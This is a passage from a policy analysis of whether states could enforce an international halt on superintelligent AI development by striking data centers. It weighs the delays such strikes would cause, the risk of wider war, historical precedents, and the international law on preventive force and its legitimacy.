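Other assumptions favor the attacker. The share of compute destroyed is an input, so the simulation does not test whether an air force could destroy 90 percent of it. It also leaves out the attacker's military losses from dozens of attacks on a nuclear power, and that power's retaliation. A year gained by bombing is also less useful than a year gained by agreement, because the target would probably use it to move its project into protected military sites, and its researchers would have little reason to share safety work with the country that had attacked them.

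### A small holdout without new chips

The simulation does not study the case in which air strikes look most useful, a small country that already has some chips and cannot get more. Its losses would be permanent, so it would have to wait for better algorithms to make up for them. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *a* each year, and a share *s* of the chips survives, the delay in years is:

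ln(1/*s*) / ln(*a*)

| Share of chips destroyed | Computation needed falls 1.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 years | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 90% | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 11.4 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |

If progress continues at its present rate of roughly threefold a year, destroying 90 percent of a holdout's chips would put it about two years behind and keep it there, while the superpower in the earlier example was only two months behind after three years. Research bans that slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year would lengthen the holdout's delay to almost six years. There would also be far fewer targets, perhaps only one or two.

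A strike would do much less to enforce a low ceiling on training. If 1,600 of a holdout's 16,000 H100s survived, the holdout could still exceed MIRI's limit in about 18 days, instead of about two. To keep a country below that limit, a coalition would have to find and destroy nearly all of its chips.

The holdout's best defense would be to split up its chips before the attack. If it had hidden a tenth of them elsewhere, even a strike that destroyed every chip at its main site would cause only the delay in the table's 90 percent row. Smuggling would also shorten the delay. A country that lost 18,000 chips and could smuggle in 500 a month would replace them in three years, though each shipment would give the coalition another chance to catch the smuggling.

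## Whether enforcement would start a wider war

A coalition could destroy a holdout's chips and still end up worse off if the holdout went to war in response. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when other states bombed their nuclear sites. Governments also considered attacking the nuclear programs of China and North Korea but held back each time. Both the temptation to attack early and the reasons for holding back are relevant to what a coalition could safely do about AI.

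### Why a declining power might attack

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war takes lives and money, two governments could usually both do better by agreeing on a settlement that reflects the likely result of fighting. Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail to agree is that a government whose power is growing cannot bind itself to behave well later.

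Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. State A has a 70 percent chance of winning today, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. Now suppose B is about to acquire something that will cut A's chance to 30 percent. After that, A can hope for 40 at most. B could offer to let A keep 65 forever, which is better for both than fighting now, but nothing would force B to keep that promise once it was stronger. If B has nothing else to give in the meantime, A does better by attacking.

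In this example, A is tempted to go to war because its chance of winning will fall by 40 points, while a war would do only 20 points of damage to the two sides combined. If nuclear retaliation raised the damage to 60 points each, the total of 120 would exceed any possible fall in A's chance of winning, and A would accept its decline.

For this to apply to a suspected AI project, a government must believe that the project will shift power dramatically, and it must doubt the builder's promises. Outsiders can't check a promise not to misuse a finished superintelligence, so that promise is nearly worthless, but they can partly check a promise not to build one. A well-inspected halt would therefore remove the motive for preventive war along with the project. The attack must also prevent the shift. If bombing only delays the project by a year or two, the attacker suffers all the harm of a war for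 little gain.

The account fits the fear of domination better than the fear of losing control. If a superintelligence would kill everyone, the builder would lose too, and two governments that agreed on this would have nothing to fight over. A war would come from their disagreement about the danger. Fearon's other main explanation, that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, is closer to this case. Other governments would struggle to tell a builder's honest assurance that its system is safe from a dishonest one.

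The holdout also faces a commitment problem. A coalition can promise to leave it alone once it gives up its chips, but the holdout will then be weaker and less able to resist if the coalition breaks that promise. Some governments might therefore fight rather than disarm. Libya's experience suggests such a promise may be worth little, since Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programs in 2003 and was overthrown in 2011 by rebels backed by NATO air strikes.

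Fearon has since argued that AI gives the great powers little reason to attack each other, in a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks a nuclear-armed state could still destroy an attacker's cities even if the attacker had AGI. If AI could hack nuclear command systems, the state could disconnect them from outside networks. If AI made missile defense perfect, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance. He adds that an attacker could not test a disarming attack before relying on it.

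This is a strong argument against bombing a rival out of fear of conquest. It doesn't address the main fear behind a halt, which is that AI systems could themselves threaten security. Fearon wrote that he had no considered view on that threat. He also conceded that if one may imagine any capability that physics allows, the only rational course would be to destroy all such work immediately, by force if necessary. He meant this as a reason to avoid such speculation, but some supporters of a halt believe something close to the premise.

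Governments may also act on fears that Fearon considers mistaken. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, argued that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them in a first strike, they may attack even if such a strike is impossible.

### Attacking a state that was building nothing

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons. If everyone could see those decisions, the threat of preventive war would deter governments from building, and there would be no war. But a government that can build in secret may be tempted to present its rivals with a finished weapon. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one. Debs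 and Monteiro used the theory to explain the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

A simplified version shows how often such attacks might go wrong. Suppose a strike does the attacker 10 units of harm whether or not the suspect is building, and missing a real project does 50. A strike then makes sense only if the chance that the suspect is building is above 20 percent. Rivals would have no reason to attack if suspects never built anything, but without the threat of attack, suspects would build. The two sides therefore settle where 20 percent of suspects are building and their rivals attack some of the time, which means four out of five attacks hit a state that was building nothing.

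Better weapons make this worse. If the loss from a strike falls to 5, attacks become worthwhile at a 10 percent chance of guilt, and nine out of ten are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro also found, in a fuller model, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit states that are not arming. Extreme fear of missing a project has a similar effect. If a missed project means a loss of 1,000 and a strike means a loss of 10, a government would attack on a 1 percent suspicion and be wrong 99 times out of 100.

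These figures assume that the attacker knows nothing about any particular suspect, so intelligence about specific suspects would reduce the errors, though unevenly for AI. Satellites can show a large data center, but one that serves chatbots looks much like one that trains a forbidden model. An innocent government can admit inspectors, but Iraq did so and was still invaded in 2003.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagree about whether a longer run-up to AGI makes such errors more or less likely. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is a long, ambiguous one before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger because competitors cut corners. If Kreps is right, a halt would deliberately prolong the most dangerous period. Good inspections would make that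 period less ambiguous, but only in the countries that admit inspectors.

### China in the 1960s

President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb enough to consider joint action with the Soviet Union. In July 1963 he asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against China's nuclear program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, sabotage and a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

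Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. He also warned that bombers might miss undiscovered sites. That September, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but they were willing to discuss a joint attack with the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador did not take up the idea, and China tested a bomb on October 16.

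American intelligence expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack on the plant that analysts thought was making plutonium might not have stopped the test.

Supporters of restraint can cite this case, since China got the bomb and the disaster some officials feared did not follow. But the planner argued that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb, and nobody who accepts the single-project premise would say that about superintelligence.

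The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. In March 1969 its troops fought Chinese soldiers over an island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but had few weapons it could deliver. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration made clear it would not welcome a war. In September a Soviet journalist with ties to the KGB hinted in a London newspaper that an attack was possible.

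China agreed to border talks in October, so the threats probably achieved something. But they also nearly backfired. China's leaders suspected that the arrival of the Soviet negotiators might be cover for a surprise attack, so they left Beijing and put their forces on alert. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was bluffing. Either way, China kept its nuclear weapons, and a coalition enforcing a halt would be demanding much more than border talks.

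### North Korea in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began removing fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, which would let it extract plutonium for several bombs. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough for one or two. William Perry, the US defense secretary, had a plan to destroy the site with conventional weapons and was confident that the attack itself would work.

Perry was much less confident about what would follow, and he did not recommend the strike. Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. American commanders estimated that in the first 90 days, a war would kill or wound 52,000 American troops and 490,000 South Korean troops, not counting civilians.

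Even the milder option could have started a war. The United States was seeking UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war, so the Pentagon wanted to send reinforcements before the sanctions took effect. North Korea might have read the reinforcements as preparation for an invasion. On June 16, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing how many troops to send, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the program. The Agreed Framework followed in October.

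The main restraint on a US strike against North Korea in 1994 was conventional artillery aimed at Seoul, and a state that refuses an AI halt could have the same protection without nuclear weapons if it has a vulnerable neighbor. The case also complicates the usual advice to try sanctions first, because the target decides whether to treat sanctions as an act of war.

### The 2026 dispute over Chinese data centers

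Jacob Stokes, a former White House national security official, wrote the CNAS report on AGI published on August 27, 2026. The exercise on intervening to stop China is one of its nine main recommendations, none of which proposes bombing. Others are to put AGI on the agenda of talks with Beijing and to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), Stokes wrote that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leading state's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattacks. He thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation."

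The headlines about bombing followed an online event on September 3, which the South China Morning Post reported the next day. At the event, Stokes said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. The newspaper connected these remarks with options in his report that included strikes on data centers before China developed AGI. He acknowledged that such strikes could lead to general war. Much of the coverage failed to distinguish planning for a decision from recommending it, though a rival's military planners would have reason to take notice of either.

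William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said it would be reckless to bomb data centers over how China might one day use them. The Chinese news site Guancha made a similar point in *"Utterly Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centers* (2026), a commentary carried by China.com. It accepted that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. Peng Jiahao, a Shanghai AI researcher, attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety, according to the headline of KanKanNews' *AI Expert: Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows the US Is Getting Anxious* (2026).

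The most detailed Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, who stressed that he was writing as a private citizen. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, China Should Hit Back at Targets on Its Soil* (Hu, 2026), he wrote that China should treat an attack as a declaration of war and strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific, then targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. He said he hoped to prevent a war by making Americans afraid to start one.

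Hu suggested putting a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile for the attack on American soil. That is one of the most dangerous ideas in the exchange, because the United States could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear until the missile landed.

Hu noted that officials in neither country had publicly discussed such a showdown, so his essay is poor evidence of what Beijing would do. But it does show how easily a limited strike on computers could look like the start of a war. Yam News' *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing Chinese AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026), a Taiwanese account, reported that the two governments were preparing for formal talks on AI safety at the time. They reached the September agreement on a regular dialogue despite the dispute.

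### Exercises on AI crises

RAND has run exercises close to the kind that Stokes recommended. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, in which a simulated national security adviser guided participants as they advised an American president. The participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

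Participants' recommendations depended largely on what they already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored speeding up American work or countering China's. Participants who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. All of them had to judge technical claims they could not easily check.

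This fits the theory of preventive war, because the pressure to act came from the expected shift in power and the shortage of time. It also suggests that bypassing normal procedures would remove safeguards when a false alarm would be most dangerous. But Predd and colleagues scripted China's moves, so the exercise could not show how Chinese leaders would respond to an attack. Six runs are also too few to show how often an AI crisis would lead to war.

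Other exercises also leave open whether enforcement would start a wider war. Players in the sabotage games that MIRI's David Abecassis watched did not risk losing their own cities. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, lists global war among the possible results of faster competition between AI superpowers but does not show that it is likely.

### Circumstances that raise the danger

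A government that does not know which actions will provoke an attack may provoke one by accident. Vague red lines are a familiar problem for MAIM, and a treaty with a fixed training limit would have clearer ones. Brundage sees an important difference between a surprise attack and a threat to enforce well-defined standards. He recommends graded responses, each with a specified trigger. MIRI's draft has precise limits, but its exception for urgent cases weakens the graded responses.

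The location of data centers also affects the risk of a wider war. Leaders would find it hard to hold back after a strike that killed many civilians. The remote sites that *Superintelligence Strategy* favored would put fewer civilians at risk, but they may be close to other sensitive targets. Many of the data centers that Bloomberg found in Chinese planning documents were to be built in Yiwu, a county in the Hami region of Xinjiang. Hami also has one of China's large fields of nuclear missile silos. Chinese commanders who saw bombers or missiles approaching Hami would have only minutes to decide whether the target was the data centers or the silos.

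Some data centers may serve both civilian and military users. The Pentagon buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Chinese armed forces have sought advanced AI chips. If a data center under attack also supported military communications or early warning, its loss could look like preparation for a larger attack. An attacker might also have to destroy radars and air defenses to reach a site deep inside China, so even a narrow operation would resemble the start of a general war.

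Cyberattacks could add to the confusion. Tsinghua CISS, a university security institute in Beijing, warns that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier at a time when the great powers deeply mistrust each other. During a crisis over a data center, either government might blame the other for an attack by criminals or a third country.

### Circumstances that lower it

A warning gives the target time to comply or evacuate the site. It can also limit retaliation. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran gave notice before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar. Nobody died in the missile attack, and a ceasefire began the next day. However, a warning also gives the target time to move its chips.

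Limited aims also helped prevent a wider war in June 2025, because the American government said it was attacking only Iran's nuclear program. The calm lasted eight months, until a war in which the United States attacked much more than nuclear sites. A future holdout may therefore doubt any promise to attack only its data centers, including the ban on regime change in MIRI's draft.

Staying silent about a strike can sometimes reduce the risk of a wider war more than a promise can. Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 strike on Syria's reactor until 2018, and Syria denied that the site was a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad could therefore avoid retaliating without admitting a humiliation. MIRI's draft requires a public statement after a Protective Action, which would make it harder for the target state to hold back in this way.

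Joint action by the United States and China would probably do the most to prevent a wider war, because most small holdouts would then have no great power to protect them. Kennedy and Johnson wanted Soviet consent for an attack on China, and in 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how the Americans would react to a Soviet attack on it. Neither country got the other's consent, and neither attacked.

A strike on North Korea could bring in Russia even if China had approved it, unless Russia had joined the halt. North Korea signed a mutual defense treaty with Russia in June 2024 and has sent troops to fight Ukraine. Joint action by the United States and China would not help if either country were the holdout.

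### What the record can say about probability

Past attacks on nuclear programs are too few to give a reliable estimate of the risk of war. Since the Second World War, states have begun three peacetime attacks to stop a nuclear program, against Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in June 2025. The first two led to no war, and the third began a 12-day war. With one war in three attacks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

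The closest evidence on enforcement against nuclear-armed states comes from direct clashes between nuclear powers. Five examples are the clashes between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025, and India and China in 2020. None led to the use of nuclear weapons. But if each clash had carried a 45 percent chance of nuclear use, there would have been a 5 percent chance that all five ended without it. Five cases are therefore enough to rule out a very high risk per clash, but too few to tell a 1 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

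These clashes may also be poor guides to a strike on an AI project. Most were over disputed territory, and the governments tried to keep them limited. Leaders who believed a data center was essential to their country's survival might accept greater risks to protect it. On the other hand, Ukraine damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and the attack did not threaten to disarm Russia, which still had most of its arsenal.

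The 5 percent chance of war used earlier to compare a strike with an AI catastrophe is therefore only an assumption. The evidence is better for ranking targets by risk. A small state with no nuclear weapons, no powerful ally and no neighbor's capital within range would be the least dangerous to attack. Attacking North Korea would be far more dangerous, as Perry concluded before it had tested a bomb. Attacking the United States or China would be worse still, and no state has ever bombed a major nuclear power to deny it a technology.

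## Whether enforcement by force could be lawful and legitimate

Even a strike that carried little risk of war could be illegal, and governments that considered it illegal would be less willing to share intelligence, open their airspace or stay out of the fight. MIRI's draft treaty bases early action on the right of self-defense. Under existing law, this is a weak basis for bombing a data center that has not yet produced anything dangerous. The UN Security Council could provide a stronger basis by authorizing force, but its permanent members could veto action against themselves.

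### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. There are two main exceptions. Under Article 51, a state may defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs." Under Chapter VII, the Security Council may authorize force to deal with a threat to international peace.

The ban also covers threats, which is a problem for a strategy built on deterrence. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, reasoned that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. Announcing a strike in advance, as Yudkowsky recommends, would therefore be illegal if the strike itself would be.

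Sabotage counts as force if it does enough physical damage. The Tallinn Manual on cyberwarfare, written by twenty legal experts for a NATO-affiliated center in Estonia, classifies Stuxnet as a use of force, but the experts disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. Malware that ruined a training run without harming any hardware would be harder to classify.

### Self-defense against a training run

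Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the "scale and speed" of the danger may require action before superintelligence exists. Lawyers usually judge claims of self-defense before an attack by a test that arose from an 1837 incident, in which British forces crossed into New York and burned the Caroline, a steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

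Some lawyers think Article 51 of the UN Charter abolished any right to strike first, because it refers to an attack that "occurs." Many others accept force against an imminent attack. A half-built data center is neither an attack nor an imminent one. A project days from building superintelligence might be urgent enough to count as imminent, but it would still not be an attack. A government that loses control of its AI does not mean to harm anyone, just as a laboratory that is careless with a virus is not attacking its neighbors. The self-defense claim is stronger if the government plans to use superintelligence to disarm its rivals.

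The best legal argument for the draft is that imminence should depend on when the last chance to act will be, as well as on how soon an attack would come. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments also consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to prevent it. The British government later adopted this approach. It fits a danger that nobody could stop once it appeared, but Bethlehem was writing about attacks that armed groups were planning, and a government relying on his approach would still have to show that an attack was coming.

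After bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, Israel told the Security Council that this had been its last chance to act, because bombing the reactor after it started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Twelve days after the raid, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. The Council also recognized Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear program, called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress.

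The debate gives some support to the case for preventive force. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States voted for the resolution only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. This left open whether a strike might be lawful after diplomacy had failed. The Council also rebuked Israel but imposed no sanctions.

Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for Protective Actions. They also cite Chapter VII of the UN Charter as recognizing states' right to protect themselves. But what powerful states do becomes law only if states generally accept it as lawful. The United States has never publicly defended Stuxnet as lawful. It did defend the 2025 strikes to the Security Council as collective self-defense with Israel, but many governments rejected that claim. Chapter VII gives the Security Council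 the power to authorize force, so it better supports seeking the Council's permission than acting without it.

A government might instead admit that a strike broke the law and plead necessity. In 1967 Britain bombed the wreck of the Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that had run aground outside British waters, to burn off the oil before it reached the coast. The UN's International Law Commission, which drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, uses this as an example of necessity. But the ship was abandoned, so the case is a weak precedent for bombing a country that objects. Under the same rules, necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot waive it by agreement, and the ban on aggression is one of these norms.

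### States that signed and states that did not

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A coalition therefore cannot make an outsider's existing chips illegal, though it can refuse to sell the outsider chips, because its members may choose their customers. It also cannot create consent by threatening to bomb a country that won't sign, because Article 52 of the same convention voids any treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force.

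A member that cheats is more exposed, because other members may respond with countermeasures, acts that would normally be illegal but are permitted in answer to another state's breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not involve force. The table gives the likely legal position when the Security Council has not acted.

| Measure | Against a member that breaks the halt | Against a state that never joined |
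|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Lawful | Usually lawful, unless a trade agreement forbids it |
| Freezing government assets | Probably lawful as a countermeasure | Doubtful |
| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Possibly lawful as a countermeasure | Probably unlawful |
| Destroying a data center | Unlawful outside self-defense, unless the member's advance consent is valid | Unlawful outside self-defense |

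States that joined the draft treaty would arguably have agreed in advance to the use of force against them. Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. Under a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's constitution, and each kept the right to act alone with the "sole aim" of restoring it. Turkey used this clause to justify an invasion in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. The coup collapsed within days, but Turkey went on to occupy more than a third of the island and still has troops there. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether the clause allowed force at all.

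Article XII could also endanger the rest of the halt. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and its parties cannot save it by dropping the offending article. If a court decided that Article XII authorized aggression against outsiders, the limits on training could be void too. A court would more likely read the article narrowly, since its stated basis is self-defense. Adding that members may use force only as the Charter allows would remove most of this danger, but it would also make the threat to outsiders much weaker.

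The members' promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions would not bind a state that had not joined. If a strike on that state was illegal, it could lawfully defend itself and ask other states to help.

Existing law may already restrict a state that builds AI recklessly, even if it has not signed an agreement to halt. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for smelter fumes that damaged farms in the United States, and in July 2025 the ICJ advised that states must take due care to prevent significant harm to the climate. Lawyers could argue that a government risking everyone's death breaches the same duty. The usual remedies would be lawsuits, compensation and countermeasures, which are slow and do not include air strikes. But the UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ whether the duty applies to AI before any state refuses to halt, and a clear opinion that it does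 would make sanctions easier to justify.

### What the Security Council could authorize

The Security Council can bind states that refuse to join a treaty, because all UN members have agreed to carry out its decisions. In April 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology, the Council unanimously passed Resolution 1540. It required every state to adopt laws against helping terrorists and other private groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The duty applied to India, Israel and Pakistan although none of them had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan voted for the resolution but objected to the Council legislating for the world.

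A Security Council resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could require every state to register large clusters and prevent private companies from exceeding a training limit. A full halt would go further than Resolution 1540, which left governments' own weapons alone and did not authorize force. However, the Council has restricted particular governments' own programs, demanding in 2006 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment and that North Korea abandon its nuclear weapons.

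The Security Council could authorize an attack only if at least nine of its 15 members voted in favor and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) vetoed it. Agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove the two most likely vetoes, but Russia could still veto an attack on North Korea. Each of the five could also veto an attack on itself. The existing legal route therefore works best against small and middle powers that no permanent member would protect.

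*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties as precedents for verification, then adds that signatories may need military force against a determined state. Those treaties leave enforcement by force to the UN Security Council and give their members no power to use it themselves. Under the biological and chemical conventions, members can take serious violations to the Council. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets a member attack without the Council's approval.

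A UN panel considered the same problem in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. It accepted force against imminent attacks, but concluded that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive force should take its case to the Security Council, which could authorize it. The panel thought letting one state act preventively on its own would mean letting all states do so. This is a serious objection to Article XII, because China, Russia or India could copy the article's reasoning to justify an attack on any technology they feared.

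### Data centers as targets in war

Once fighting begins, a separate body of law governs what each side may attack, regardless of who was right to start it. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The United States has not joined this agreement but accepts the basic definition. It also treats some industries that sustain an enemy's war effort as lawful targets, which most other countries do not.

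A data center that guides drones or stores military intelligence can meet this test, even if it also has civilian customers. One that is training a dangerous model for a private company may not, because the risk that the model will escape its makers' control is not a contribution to military action, however many people it might kill. The law was written to deal with enemies who build weapons rather than civilians who might cause an accident. An attacker would have a better case if the refusing state intended to give the model to its armed forces.

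Even if the site is a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage." When a data center serves hospitals and banks, most lawyers would count a patient's death as civilian harm if it foreseeably resulted from doctors losing access to records or equipment. They generally would not count the inconvenience to customers who can't use a payment app, as happened after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites. Lawyers disagree about whether destroying civilian data counts as damage to an object.

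The advantage has to be concrete because otherwise a very large speculative benefit could justify anything. Suppose an attacker believes a project has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Stopping it would save 800 million lives on average, or 80 million if the chance were only 1 percent. No plausible number of hospital patients killed as a result would look excessive beside those figures. People who believe the risk is real may find the rule perverse, but it protects civilians from attackers whose estimates are wrong.

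Attackers must also take practical precautions. If cutting a power line would stop the training run for long enough, they should do that rather than destroy the building, and they should warn civilians when they can. A government that deliberately mixes hospital systems with a forbidden project breaks its own duty to keep civilians away from targets, but the attacker must still take harm to those civilians into account. Existing law limits civilian harm more strictly than MIRI's draft does, since it requires an attacker to call off an attack that would do excessive harm, even if the mission then fails.

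Under the earlier MIRI draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would try not to keep AI chips in the same facility as unrelated computers. This would help because hospital databases would then be somewhere else, although any AI services the hospitals used would still depend on the chips.

### Force that is illegal but legitimate

A strike could break the law and still be justified. An independent commission led by the South African judge Richard Goldstone concluded that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, carried out to protect civilians in Kosovo without the Security Council's permission, was illegal but legitimate. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, Buchanan and Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy. An institution is morally legitimate if it has a right to make rules and people have reason to obey them because it made them, and sociologically legitimate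 if people generally believe it has that right. An enforcer needs some sociological legitimacy to be effective, because a body that others consider illegitimate is more likely to provoke a backlash.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq damaged confidence in preventive force. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) argued that the failure to find the expected weapons and the disorder after the invasion would make it nearly impossible to build a consensus for another preventive war, even among Americans. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive War a Useful Tool*, hoped the idea would survive in a more limited and legitimate form, because governments might still need it against terrorism or the spread of weapons. In 2025, the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without first building a consensus. In a CNN poll that week, 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the strikes and 44 percent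 approved.

That poll is only a rough guide to AI. Surveys on superintelligence have mostly asked whether anyone should build it, and a person who answers no may still oppose bombing a country that tries. Support for an attack would probably depend on whether the target had nuclear weapons. Opinion in the countries most likely to be targeted matters at least as much, but would be harder to measure.

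### Making preventive force accountable

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that preventive force can be justified only within an institution that protects weak countries from unwarranted attack without leaving everyone exposed to the dangers of doing nothing. Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states. It would present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to let an impartial body examine the results.

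Unusually, the plan would hold both sides accountable for their judgment. The attackers would face sanctions if the reviewers found the attack unjustified or excessive, and the states that had opposed it would face sanctions if the reviewers found it justified. If the Security Council blocked the attack, the states supporting it could take their case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. The table compares this plan with MIRI's November draft.

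| Buchanan and Keohane's plan | MIRI's November draft |
|---|---|
| A contract with a diverse group of states | The treaty itself, if enough different states join |
| Evidence presented before the attack | No such duty; a public statement of purpose at the start or later |
| Review by an impartial body | Review by the Executive Council, led by the United States and China |
| Sanctions for an unjustified attack | Possible, if both countries agree |
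| Sanctions for opposing a justified attack | None |
| A second forum if the Security Council refuses | None needed, since any member may act alone |

The penalties would influence how much evidence governments demand. Let *x* be the chance that an accusation is true, *F* the penalty for supporting an attack on an innocent state, and *G* the penalty for blocking an attack on a guilty one. A government that cared only about the penalties would support the attack when:

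*x* > *F* / (*F* + *G*)

If the penalties for wrongly approving and wrongly blocking an attack were equal, the body deciding whether to approve it would require the accusation to be more likely true than false. If the penalty for wrongly blocking an attack were nine times as large as the other, it would accept a 10 percent chance that the accusation was true. States could therefore debate the standard of proof openly when they set the penalties, before anyone was accused.

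Superintelligence weakens this system because nobody may be able to collect *G*. If a government blocks an attack and the project then kills everyone, no reviewers will be left to impose sanctions. If the builder instead becomes all-powerful, it will protect the governments that shielded it. Attackers who were wrong would still face their penalty, so the system would tend to favor inaction. However, governments that feared for their own survival would care more about that than about any fine.

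Reviewers would also struggle to decide who had been right. In Iraq, inspectors could establish that there were no weapons. After a strike on a data center, inspectors could count the wrecked chips and perhaps recover records of a training run, but they could not observe the catastrophe the run might have caused. They could judge whether the site had broken an agreed limit much more reliably than whether it had been dangerous.

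Other philosophers have doubted that better procedures are enough. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputed Buchanan and Keohane's argument on moral grounds. A common objection to all preventive war is that its victims have not yet done the wrong they are punished for. A builder can raise this objection less easily if it has already broken a promise to keep to the halt. Lango doubts that a state acting alone can satisfy the principles of just war, which would count against Article XII even if some collective strikes were acceptable.

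Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became skeptical of a coalition of democracies, partly because China and Russia would see it as a hostile alliance. Such a coalition would make no sense as a second forum for a halt that China helps to lead. They preferred to let a state choose in advance which other states could intervene on its territory, and under what conditions. An AI halt could borrow this idea, but their version lets a legitimate government withdraw its consent at any time, including when the halt needs it most.

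### A council led by the two AI superpowers

The United States and China would police a technology in which they lead the world. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would give both of them everything it learned, unfiltered, while other members would have no equal right to it. A third country accused of cheating could therefore face two accusers who had seen all the evidence and would also vote on the verdict.

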